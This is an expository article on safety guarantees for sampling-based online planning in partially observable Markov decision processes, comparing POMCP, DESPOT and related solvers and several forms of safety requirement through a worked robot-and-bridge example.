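# Safety guarantees for sampling-based online planning under partial observability

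## Planning by simulation when the state is hidden

Online planning under partial observability means choosing actions one at a time for an agent that cannot see the true state of its surroundings. Before each step, a program simulates many possible futures that fit what the agent has observed so far, and picks the action whose futures went best on average. After the agent acts and receives a new observation, the program repeats the process. Roboticists use the method for navigation, driving and work alongside people, where sensors are noisy and there are too many possible situations to plan for in advance.

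A safety guarantee for such a planner is a proof that the agent will avoid certain unsafe states, either always or with a stated probability. Standard planners have no such guarantee. They aim for a high average return, which does not prove that the agent is safe, as Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) point out in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*.

### The model and the belief

The usual model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the following parts:

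- the sets $S$, $A$ and $O$ of possible states, actions and observations;
- the transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- the observation probability $Z(s',a,o)$ of receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- the reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
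- a probability distribution $b_0$ over the starting state.

The agent has access only to its past actions and observations, which make up its history, $h_t = (a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. A policy assigns an action (or a probability distribution over actions) to every history. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$. The value $V^\pi(h)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return from history $h$ onwards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

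A history says something about the hidden state without settling it. The belief $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ given the history. When the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \eta\, Z(s',a,o) \sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor $Z$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others, and the constant $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so a policy that uses beliefs can perform as well as one that uses full histories.

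Some safety questions depend only on which states remain possible, not on their exact probabilities in the belief. The set of possible states is the belief support, $\mathrm{Supp}(b) = \{s \in S : b(s) > 0\}$. It includes even a state with a probability of one in a million.

### The bridge example

A robot stands in front of a bridge that is sound with probability 0.98 and cracked with probability 0.02. The robot cannot tell which by looking. If it crosses a sound bridge, it receives a reward of 10. If it crosses a cracked bridge, it falls, which is the unsafe outcome, and receives 0. A detour gives a reward of 6 and carries no risk. Before deciding, the robot may inspect the bridge once, which reduces its reward by 1 and gives the correct result with probability 0.9. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$).

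In the model, the hidden part of the state is the bridge's condition, and the only informative observation is the inspection report. A "sound" report has probability $0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.884$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a crack after this report is $0.002/0.884$, or about 0.0023. A "cracked" report has the remaining probability of 0.116, and the probability of a crack after it is $0.018/0.116$, or about 0.155. This probability is low even though the inspection is right nine times in ten, because sound bridges are so much more common than cracked ones that most "cracked" reports are false alarms. The belief support is {sound, cracked} before the inspection and after either report, because either report can be wrong.

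Three policies will do for comparison. Crossing at once has an expected return of $0.98 \times 10 = 9.8$ and a 0.02 probability of a fall. The cautious alternative is to inspect, cross on a "sound" report and take the detour otherwise. The robot then pays 1 in every run, crosses a sound bridge with probability 0.882, and detours with probability 0.116:

$$-1 + 0.882 \times 10 + 0.116 \times 6 = 8.516$$

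It falls only if the bridge is cracked and the inspection misses the crack, which has probability $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$. Taking the detour straight away returns 6 with no risk.

| Policy | Expected return | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 9.8 | 0.02 |
| Inspect, cross only on a "sound" report | 8.516 | 0.002 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 |

The inspection cuts the risk by a factor of ten but lowers the expected return by 1.284, of which 1 is the fee and 0.284 comes from detours that were mostly unnecessary. It has no value for maximising return, because even after a "cracked" report, crossing has an expected payoff of about 8.45, well above the detour's 6. A policy that maximises return would therefore skip the inspection, since it would cross regardless of the report.

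### Searching online with POMCP

With one bridge and two possible conditions, a person can work out the best policy by hand. Real problems are much harder. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes two obstacles. The "curse of dimensionality" is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and beliefs are distributions over all of those states. The "curse of history" is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Offline planning, which computes a policy for every belief before the agent starts, faces both in full. Online planning deals only with the agent's current belief, but it must finish before the next action is due.

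In 2010 Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced the online planner on which much later work builds, Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning, or POMCP. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that grows a tree of possible futures by repeated random simulation. Each node in POMCP's tree stands for a history $h$ and stores a visit count $N(h)$, an average return $V(h)$ and a collection of particles, which are sampled states that stand in for the belief. The method needs no table of probabilities, only a simulator that takes a state and an action and produces a next state, an observation and a reward. One simulation goes like this:

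1. POMCP draws a particle from the collection at the root and treats it as the true state for the length of this simulation.
2. It descends the tree. At each history $h$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of
$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$
where $ha$ is the history $h$ followed by $a$. The simulator supplies a next state and an observation, and the observation determines which branch comes next.
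3. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, POMCP adds one node for it.
4. From there it finishes with a rollout: it picks actions by a simple default rule, often uniformly at random, until the discount has made further rewards negligible or the run ends.
5. It passes the return back up the path, raises each visit count by one, and moves each average towards the new result by $V(ha) \leftarrow V(ha) + (R - V(ha))/N(ha)$, where $R$ is the return from that point on.

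When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root, this time without the square-root term.

That term is an exploration bonus. Suppose that POMCP has run 100 simulations on the bridge. In 80 of them it crossed at once, and the bridge was sound in 78 of those, for an average return of 9.75. In ten it took the detour, for an average of 6. In the last ten it inspected first, and the random rollouts then crossed safely seven times and detoured three times, for an average of 7.8. Set $c$ to 10, about the gap between the best and worst returns (Silver and Veness chose $c$ in roughly this way). The bonus is 2.4 for crossing and 6.8 for each of the other two, so the scores are about 12.1 for crossing, 12.8 for the detour and 14.6 for inspecting. The next simulation will inspect, although crossing has the best average. As each action is tried more often, its bonus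 shrinks, and the choice depends more on the averages.

After the agent takes a real action and receives a real observation, POMCP makes the matching node the new root and discards the rest of the tree. To get particles for the new belief, it draws old particles, runs each through the simulator with the action just taken, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation equals the real one. If the robot on the bridge has inspected it and received a "sound" report, the bridge will be cracked in about two of every thousand particles kept.

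This takes little computation and needs no formula for $Z$, but over a long run the particles can collapse to a few distinct states. To counter this, Silver and Veness added altered copies of existing particles, for instance by swapping the positions of two ships in the game Battleship. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) note in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* that the number of particles needed to avoid such a collapse can grow exponentially with the dimension of the state.

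Silver and Veness proved that if the belief at the root is exact, the horizon is finite and $c is suitable, the values in the search tree converge to the optimal values, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to $\log N/N$. The random scatter around the average shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) notes, so halving it takes about four times as many simulations. A user cannot work out from either rate how far off the answer may be when the search stops, and Ye and colleagues point out that the worst-case running time of this kind of search is a tower of nested exponentials.

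Bounds that hold after a finite number of simulations are recent. Barenboim and Indelman derived deterministic ones, which hold with certainty, for discrete POMDPs. The first probabilistic ones for this kind of tree search came in May 2026 in Kong and Indelman's *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, which replaces the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the visit count. The paper proves that after $n$ simulations, the corrected planner's root value is too high by $n^{\eta-1}z$ or more with probability at most $\beta z^{-\xi}$, and the same bound applies to its being too low. Here $\eta$ lies between 1/2 and 1, $z$ is any number from 1 upwards, and $\beta$ and $\xi$ are constants. This is an advance on a purely asymptotic result, but practitioners probably can't easily compute the bound, because $\beta$ depends on, among other things, the gap between the best action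 and the runner-up, which the search is partly meant to find.

POMCP performed well from the start. On RockSample, a benchmark in which a Mars rover must work out which rocks are worth sampling, it matched a leading offline solver on a map with 247,808 states, using 4 seconds of online computation compared with about 1,000 seconds offline. It also handled a version with over 7 million states. On PocMan, a partially observable Pac-Man with around $10^{56}$ states, it averaged a return of 260 without any domain knowledge, compared with 130 for rollouts without a search tree. Being caught by a ghost subtracts 100 from the return, and eating ten pellets adds it back.

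### Fixed scenarios and continuous spaces

POMCP draws fresh random outcomes in every simulation, whereas DESPOT, the other widely used design, fixes a set of $K$ scenarios at the outset. Each scenario has a start state and a stream of random numbers that settles every later chance event, so a given sequence of actions always plays out the same way in it. The tree then contains only the observations that occur in some scenario. For a search $D$ steps deep, it has on the order of $|A|^D K$ nodes, compared with $|A|^D |O|^D$ for the full tree. PocMan has 4 actions and 1,024 observations, so for five steps the full tree has about $10^{18}$ nodes, and a DESPOT with 500 scenarios has about half a million. Ye and colleagues report that 500 scenarios can be enough for some large problems. The search keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value at each node and explores where the gap is widest.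 Because a large policy can overfit the sampled scenarios, DESPOT subtracts a penalty proportional to the policy's size from its estimated value.

Both designs break down when observations are continuous, like a distance reading. No two simulations produce the same number, so each opens a new branch and the tree never grows past its first layer. Progressive widening fixes this by capping the number of branches at a node at $kN^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of visits and $k$ and $\alpha$ are settings. Once a node reaches the cap, simulations reuse its existing branches. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) showed that the cap is not enough, because each node below the root still holds a single particle. The search therefore proceeds as if the state will become known after one step, and it assigns no value to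 gathering information. The paper proved that a modified version of POMCP with widening converges to this flawed solution, so running it longer does not correct the error.

POMCPOW and PFT-DPW address this problem by weighting particles by how well they explain the observation. POMCPOW adds weighted particles to a node as simulations pass through it, while PFT-DPW updates a fixed number of particles at every node (20 were enough in the tests). In a task where the agent must first walk away from its goal towards a light to find out where it is, the two averaged 56 and 57 points, against about −7 for both DESPOT and POMCP with widening alone. Both need explicit observation probabilities, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator. Both also handle continuous actions, by capping the number of actions tried at each node in the same way. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) added a more directed way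 of choosing which new actions to try.

### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has targeted individual weaknesses of these algorithms. In October 2026, Solinas and colleagues replaced the particle collection at each node with a learned summary of the belief, from which the search can generate new states, and replaced rollouts with trained neural networks. On the largest RockSample map they tested, with 20 rocks, their planner averaged 14.97. BetaZero, an earlier planner with learned networks, averaged 11.30, POMCPOW 4.33 and DESPOT 0.28. The new planner's lead over POMCPOW and DESPOT is somewhat inflated, because both ran without their usual hand-made heuristics. On a smaller map, AdaOPS, an older solver that does not learn, still scored higher. The new planner also needs training for every domain, with a simulator that reveals the hidden state.

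Online planners have also struggled with long horizons. In *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe that most online planners try every action at every node and tend to do poorly beyond about 15 steps. Their solver uses very fast motion planning to propose whole sequences of actions, and they tested it on problems that need up to 3,000 steps of lookahead. It optimises a modified objective that penalises straying from the proposed motions, so its best policy need not be the best one for the original problem.

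The third line of work aims to make planning faster. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, moved the entire search onto a graphics processor and ran up to 60,000 simulations in parallel. In a navigation task with a partly unknown map, their planner reached the goal in 94% of 200 trials, compared with 75% for DESPOT and 21% for POMCP. POMCP and DESPOT ran on an ordinary processor, so equal planning time did not mean equal computation. The same team also simulated a robot crossing a hall with 300 people, with a reward of 1,000 for getting across and a penalty of 200 for each bump into a person. The robot reached the far side in all 250 trials. It bumped into nobody when everyone in the crowd was shy, and averaged 0.8 bumps per crossing when everyone was curious.

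## Choosing a form for the safety requirement

The robot in the crowded hall lost 200 points each time it bumped into someone. A penalty like this is one of several common ways to state a safety requirement. They can lead to different behaviour on the same problem, so a designer has to pick one before picking a planner. Below, $U$ is the set of unsafe states, $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and $T$ is the length of the run, which may be infinite.

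### A penalty in the reward

The simplest option leaves the planner as it is and subtracts an amount $M$ from the reward when the agent enters an unsafe state. If the run ends there and rewards are undiscounted, the planner maximises

$$V^\pi(b_0) - M \cdot \Pr\nolimits^\pi(\text{the run enters } U)$$

In the bridge example, crossing at once then scores $9.8 - 0.02M$, inspecting first scores $8.516 - 0.002M$, and the detour scores 6. Crossing at once is best when $M$ is below $1.284/0.018$, or about 71. Inspecting first is best from there up to $2.516/0.002 = 1{,}258$, and above that the robot should always take the detour.

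A designer who wants the risk of a fall to be below 0.01 therefore needs a penalty above 71, but can find that threshold only by working out the risk of the policies that various penalties produce. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, note that penalties can make a policy overly cautious or overly risky, depending on the numbers chosen.

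A penalty that works in one place may also fail in another. With $M = 100$, the robot inspects the bridge and falls with probability 0.002. If the detour is longer and returns 1 instead of 6, crossing at once scores 7.8 and inspecting scores 7.736. The robot therefore crosses at once, and its risk is ten times higher although the bridge is the same. If instead the bridge is better built and has a crack with probability 0.01, crossing at once scores 8.9 and inspecting scores 8.458. The robot again crosses at once, and its risk is five times higher than on the worse bridge.

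*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) states that a large negative reward cannot guarantee a bound on the probability of a violation. A partial exception arises when some completely safe policy has return $V_{\text{safe}}$ and no policy has a return above $V_{\max}$ before penalties. An optimal policy then has a risk of at most $(V_{\max} - V_{\text{safe}})/M$, since otherwise the safe policy would score higher. For the bridge with $M = 1{,}000$, this bound is 0.0038. But it requires a known safe policy and an exact optimum, and an online planner only approximates the optimum. If no safe policy exists, the planner picks the least bad option without indicating that anything is wrong.

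Discounting weakens penalties further. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the penalty for a fall 50 steps ahead is discounted to less than 8% of $M$. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, point out that forcing probabilities close to 0 or 1 in this way requires a discount factor close to 1, which makes solvers scale much worse.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained POMDP keeps costs apart from rewards. Each action in each state has a cost $C(s,a) \ge 0$, and the planner solves

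$$\max_\pi V^\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, b_0\Big] \le \hat c$$

This expected-cost constraint suits quantities that matter on average, like energy use. It's less suitable for safety, because it also averages over the observations the agent might receive. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a rover in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause wheel damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

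If the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A, the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering rises to 8. The optimal policy still enters. This reading occurs in half of all runs and the expected cost in the other half is 2, so the average is exactly 5, which the limit allows. In half of its runs, therefore, the rover enters tunnel A after a reading that puts the expected cost above the limit, even though a harmless tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". Applying the limit separately after every history would prevent it.

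The best policy may also have to be randomized. If a fall from the bridge has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01, the best policy crosses at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise inspects first. Its expected return is 9.087, and its expected cost equals the limit.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* rejects both penalties and expected-cost limits because neither bounds the probability of a violation. For expected-cost limits, this is right in general but too strong for the bridge. If each entry into $U$ has cost 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the expected number of entries. That number is never less than the probability of at least one entry, so the limit $\hat c$ caps that probability too. With discounting, $\hat c$ no longer caps it, because late entries add almost nothing to the expected cost.

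### A limit on the risk of the whole run

A chance constraint limits the probability directly:

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi\big(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T \,\big|\, b_0\big) \le \Delta$$

This is probably what most people have in mind when they ask for "at most a 1% chance of a crash". The probability can be built up backwards from the end of the run. For an agent that can see its state, *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) gives the recursion, which for a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

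$$\mathrm{ER}(s) = r(s) + \big(1 - r(s)\big) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, \mathrm{ER}(s')$$

Here $r(s)$ is the probability of a violation in state $s$, and the execution risk $\mathrm{ER}(s)$ is the probability of a violation in $s$ or later. The factor $1 - r(s)$ appears because later risk counts only if the agent is still safe.

With a risk of 0.01 at each of 100 independent steps, the recursion gives $1 - 0.99^{100}$, a 63% chance of failure over the run. To keep the risk over the whole run at 1%, the risk per step must be about 0.0001.

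When the state is hidden, the planner uses beliefs instead of states and carries only the safe part of each belief forward. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, point out the drawback that the risk and reward calculations then use different distributions of future observations.

They also object that a chance constraint imposed only at the start averages over runs with very different observations. Suppose an alarming sensor reading occurs in one run in a hundred, and the policy then does something certain to fail. In all other runs, the policy is perfectly safe. This policy meets a limit of 0.01, whether the designer writes that limit as a chance constraint or as an expected cost.

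### A limit at every belief

One way to rule out such branches is to limit the probability of being unsafe after every history $h_t$ that the policy can produce:

$$\Pr(s_t \in U \mid h_t) \le \delta$$

In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) apply a limit of this kind to both the belief predicted before each observation and the belief after it. Their 2023 version also allows a small fraction of observation sequences to break the limit. It can also limit how far the robot is likely to penetrate an obstacle in the worst cases, which distinguishes a scrape from a serious collision.

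With $\delta = 0.01$ applied to the predicted belief, the robot may not cross the bridge without inspecting it, because the predicted probability of a fall is 0.02. It may cross after a "sound" report, when the probability is 0.0023, but not after a "cracked" one, when it is 0.155. It also may not choose at random whether to cross uninspected, although that policy meets both the expected-cost constraint and the chance constraint at the same level.

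The choice between predicted and updated beliefs affects which actions the safety requirement allows. If the robot notices when it has fallen, the updated belief after a fall puts probability 1 on the unsafe state, so a limit on every updated belief forbids any crossing that carries any risk.

Whether a belief limit also bounds the risk of the whole run depends on whether the planner keeps past failures in the belief. If unsafe states are permanent and stay in the belief, the last belief of the run includes every earlier failure, so a limit of $\delta$ on every possible last belief also caps the risk of the run at $\delta$. But a robot that is still working knows it has not crashed, so Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2024 method discards the unsafe particles before each step. The limit then applies to each step separately, and the risk accumulates over the run. For example, on a route with 100 independent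 bridges, a robot that inspects each bridge and crosses only on a "sound" report always respects the predicted-belief limit of 0.01, yet it falls somewhere along the route with probability $1 - 0.998^{100}$, or 18%. Under a chance constraint of 0.01 for the whole route, it could follow this rule at only five of the bridges and would have to go around the rest.

A robot that never moves can meet any of the limits so far. Wang and colleagues deal with this by using two thresholds. Their safe-reachability objective requires that, for every possible sequence of observations, the agent arrives within a bounded number of steps at a belief with

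$$\Pr(\text{goal} \mid h_k) > 1 - \delta_1$$

and that the probability of being unsafe stays below $\delta_2$ at every belief before that. In their example, a robot hand must end up holding a cup with probability above 0.8 while the probability of a collision stays below 0.2. The objective contains no reward, so it separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones without ranking the acceptable ones.

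### No risk, and the goal reached

The strictest form in common use is the almost-sure reach-avoid requirement. With $G$ as the set of goal states, it reads

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi(\text{enter } U) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr\nolimits^\pi(\text{reach } G) = 1$$

"Almost surely" means with probability one, which is slightly weaker than "in every possible run". If a door opens with probability 1/2 at each push, a robot that keeps pushing will almost surely get through, even though it is possible for every push to fail.

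In the bridge example, only the detour qualifies. Even after a "sound" report, a crack remains in the belief support, so the robot may not cross, however small the chance of a crack. In return, the designer needs to know only which transitions and observations are possible. Errors in their probabilities do no harm as long as the model includes every possible event.

This makes the choice of noise model important. Gaussian noise, a common choice for modeling errors in a robot's motion, gives every displacement a positive probability, so almost any action might end in an obstacle and the requirement can't be met. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore cut off the tails of the distribution, since a real robot can't move arbitrarily far in one step.

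The table applies the main forms to the bridge. Returns are before any penalty.

| Requirement | Best policy | Expected return | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 50 | Cross at once | 9.8 | 0.02 |
| Penalty of 100 | Inspect, cross only on a "sound" report | 8.516 | 0.002 |
| Expected number of falls, or chance of a fall, at most 0.01 | Cross at once with probability 4/9, otherwise inspect | 9.087 | 0.01 |
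| Unsafe probability at most 0.01 at every predicted belief | Inspect, cross only on a "sound" report | 8.516 | 0.002 |
| Almost-sure reach-avoid | Detour | 6 | 0 |

A chance constraint is the natural starting point for an accident that ends the run, because its limit is the number an owner or regulator would ask about. A belief limit is worth adding if it would be indefensible to enter a danger the sensors had just detected. The almost-sure form makes sense where a safe alternative exists and performs nearly as well, or where nobody trusts the probabilities.

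### Which questions an algorithm can settle

When runs have no fixed end, no algorithm can correctly decide for every POMDP whether any policy keeps the risk below $\Delta$. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this for avoiding unsafe states. They proved the same for whether a policy can reach a given total or average reward. With undiscounted objectives, no algorithm can even approximate the best value in general. Discounted values are easier to approximate because a planner can ignore the distant future. With $\gamma = 0.95$, everything after 90 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight.

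The difficulty arises even for an agent that receives no observations and must commit to one long sequence of actions. Its chance of success may rise slowly as the sequence gets longer, and there is no general rule for how long a sequence a program must try before it can stop searching.

In their survey of known results, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Revealing POMDPs*, 2025) note that it is also undecidable whether an agent can get its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, a property called "limit-sure". Suppose that exactly one of two bridges is cracked, each equally likely, and that the robot may inspect them as often as it likes. Each report multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of one bridge or the other, so when three more reports favour one bridge than the other, the odds are 729 to 1. More inspections bring the probability of a safe crossing ever closer to 1, but it never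 reaches 1. It is easy to see that this example is limit-sure, but no algorithm can decide the question for every problem.

Requiring a probability of exactly 1 turns out to be easier. For any policy $\pi$ based on actions and observations,

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi_b(\text{enter } U) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, \Pr\nolimits^\pi_s(\text{enter } U)$$

where the subscript shows where the run starts. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is zero only if the risk is zero from every state with $b(s) > 0$. How large $b(s)$ is makes no difference. By the same argument, the agent reaches the goal with probability one from $b$ only if it does so from every state in the support. If a policy meets the requirement from one belief, it therefore meets it from every belief with the same support, a fact on which Junges and colleagues build their algorithms.

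The support can also be updated without knowing the belief. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the support $B$ becomes

$$B' = \{s' : T(s,a,s')\,Z(s',a,o) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B\}$$

A POMDP with $n$ states has infinitely many beliefs but at most $2^n - 1$ supports, so an algorithm can always answer the question by searching a finite graph.

The computation may take a very long time, since 50 states already allow about $10^{15}$ supports. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in time exponential in a polynomial of its size and is as hard as any problem solvable within such a bound, so no algorithm can solve all instances in polynomial time. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved the hardness result for reaching a goal almost surely; the result for avoiding unsafe states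 was already known. They also showed that a successful policy may need memory exponential in the number of states. If the agent can see the state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time and the policy needs no memory.

Supports are not enough for every requirement. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the hidden state is either permanently safe or may lead to disaster at any step, and the agent cannot tell which. The support stays the same after each step the agent survives, so judged by supports alone, the agent seems certain to fail eventually. But the belief shifts towards the permanently safe state with each such step, and the agent has a positive chance of staying safe forever. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a state must eventually stop recurring and analysing only the supports wrongly indicates success.

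Recent work has looked for classes of POMDPs in which questions about exact probabilities can be answered. Asadi and colleagues study "revealing" POMDPs, in which every state the agent visits has some chance of being revealed to it. They proved that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal, and that limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide. If the two bridges worked like this, the robot could wait for the state to be revealed. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) covers problems in which the state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The single bridge is one of these, because its condition never changes. An algorithm can again approximate the best probability to any precision, but it takes triply exponential time ($2^{2^{2^n}}$ already exceeds $10^{77}$ at $n = 3$), and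 nobody knows whether a faster method exists.

The problem is decidable when runs have a fixed number of steps, because a program can in principle list every deterministic policy and compute its return and risk. Wang and colleagues bound the number of steps to keep their problem tractable. But the list of policies grows quickly. With two actions and two observations, a five-step policy must specify an action for each of 31 histories, so there are $2^{31}$, or about two billion, policies.

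## What an ordinary planner's search does and does not prove

An online planner can't evaluate two billion policies before each step, so it samples. For several reasons, an action can have the best average in the sample and still lead the agent into $U$. Faster computers would help with only some of these.

### The best average can include a disaster

Even a flawless search would send the robot straight across the bridge, because 9.8 is more than 8.516. The planner would have solved its problem correctly, but the only penalty for a fall in that problem is the lost reward.

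A small penalty may not change this. In Sheng and colleagues' grid-world example, the robot earns 1,000 points for reaching a flag, loses 1 per step and 5 per collision, and overshoots its target square with probability 0.2. The expected collision penalty for a move that hits an obstacle only on an overshoot is therefore 1 point, the same as the penalty for one extra step. In the run they describe, POMCP moves the robot east when an obstacle is two squares away, and the robot overshoots into it.

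### Convergence can take too long to matter

Silver and Veness's convergence theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many simulations. To prove it, they treated each history as a state in a new, fully observable problem. They showed that POMCP's simulations have the same distribution as simulations of that problem, then applied an existing analysis of UCT, the tree search for fully observable problems from which POMCP takes its exploration bonus.

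*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) called the proof in the original UCT analysis incomplete. The logarithmic bonus comes from problems in which each action's returns are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but in a tree, the returns at a node shift as the search below it changes its choices. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) repeats the objection and concludes that UCT's averages do not concentrate around the true values as fast as the original analysis claimed. The flaw probably affects the speed of convergence more than the limit, since an action's bonus keeps growing while it goes untried, so the search eventually tries it again. Shah, Xie and Xu repaired the argument with a bonus that uses a power of the visit count, and Kong and Indelman's finite-time theorem for POMDPs builds on that repair.

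"Eventually" can be a very long time. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem in which an agent chooses up to $D$ times between stopping and going on. Stopping at the first choice pays $1 - 1/D$, stopping at the next pays $1 - 2/D$, and so on down to 0, but going on all $D$ times pays 1. Until the search has found that last reward, going on looks like a mistake at every choice. The search therefore spends most of its simulations on early exits. Let $m_d$ be the number of simulations that have gone on at least $d$ times when the search first finds the reward of 1. UCT's bonus implies

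$$m_{d-1} \ge \exp\!\left(\frac{m_d}{2D^2}\right)$$

Once $m_d$ is large enough, each step back towards the root adds another exponential. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) fixes an oversight in the original proof and puts the number of simulations for $D = 16$ at at least $e^{e^{25}}$, a number with about 31 billion digits. A binary tree of depth 16 has 65,536 leaves, so a program that checked every leaf would finish almost at once.

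The power-based bonus does better, but it still needs more than $10^{100}$ simulations for $D = 25$, where the tree has about 34 million leaves. Kong and Indelman use this bonus by default, up to a constant factor. Their theorem also holds on the chain, but its constants must be enormous there.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that such worst cases don't explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of simulations. The objection is fair, and most practical problems are probably much easier than the chain. But a safety argument needs a reason to believe that the problem at hand is one of the easier ones, and the search doesn't provide that reason. On the chain, the averages appear to settle at about $1 - 1/D$ long before the search finds the better route.

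Large penalties slow convergence on ordinary problems as well. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that when returns vary widely, the averages need a huge number of simulations to converge. Without a penalty, the return from crossing the bridge has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a handful of simulations gives a decent average. With a penalty of 1,000 for a fall, the standard deviation is 141, and the search must simulate about 20,000 crossings to bring the standard error down to 1.

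### Hazards that no particle represents

The convergence theorem also assumes an exact belief at the root, whereas POMCP approximates it with a finite collection of particles. If a hazard has probability $p$, then $n$ independent particles all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For the bridge, where $p = 0.02$, 100 particles all miss the hazard with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. When that happens, every simulated crossing succeeds and the estimated return is exactly 10. Running more simulations doesn't help, because they all start from the same 100 particles.

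Rarer hazards require many more particles. A collection of 10,000 particles misses a one-in-10,000 hazard about 37% of the time. To cut the chance of a miss to one in a thousand, a planner needs about $6.9/p$ particles, where $p$ is the probability of the hazard. That is 345 particles for the bridge, 69,000 for the one-in-10,000 hazard and 6.9 million for a one-in-a-million hazard.

A hazard missing from the particles can also stay missing after the robot observes evidence of it. Suppose that all 100 particles have a sound bridge, and the robot inspects the bridge and gets a "cracked" report. A sound bridge produces a false alarm one time in ten, so POMCP can easily find particles that match the report, but the bridge is sound in all of them. The correct probability of a crack has risen from 0.02 to 0.155, but the planner's estimate is still zero, and no later report can raise it. Silver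 and Veness's altered copies would help only if the designer had included an alteration that cracks the bridge.

Safety checks that run on particles have the same weakness. Sheng and colleagues warn that their method can approve a dangerous action if an unsafe state is missing from the particles.

### Shallow trees, random endings and exploratory actions

With Silver and Veness's settings, POMCP's simulations stop after about 90 steps. If a one-way corridor ends in an unavoidable fall after 100 steps, the search adds no penalty for entering it.

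The search tree usually ends much earlier, and rollouts supply the rest of the estimate. On the bridge, a uniformly random rollout after an inspection is equally likely to cross or detour, regardless of the report. Inspecting then seems to be worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 9.8 + 0.5 \times 6 = 6.9$, although a robot that acts on the report gets 8.516. Rollouts can likewise make a narrow ledge look deadly even though a careful robot could walk along it safely.

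Large observation spaces make the trees shallower still. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) tested planners on Laser Tag, in which a robot with eight noisy range sensors chases an evader. The sensors can produce about a million observations, so few simulations share a branch. With one second of planning per step, POMCP scored an average of −16.0, compared with about −9.0 for Sparse-PFT, a planner from the same paper that carries a full set of weighted particles through the tree.

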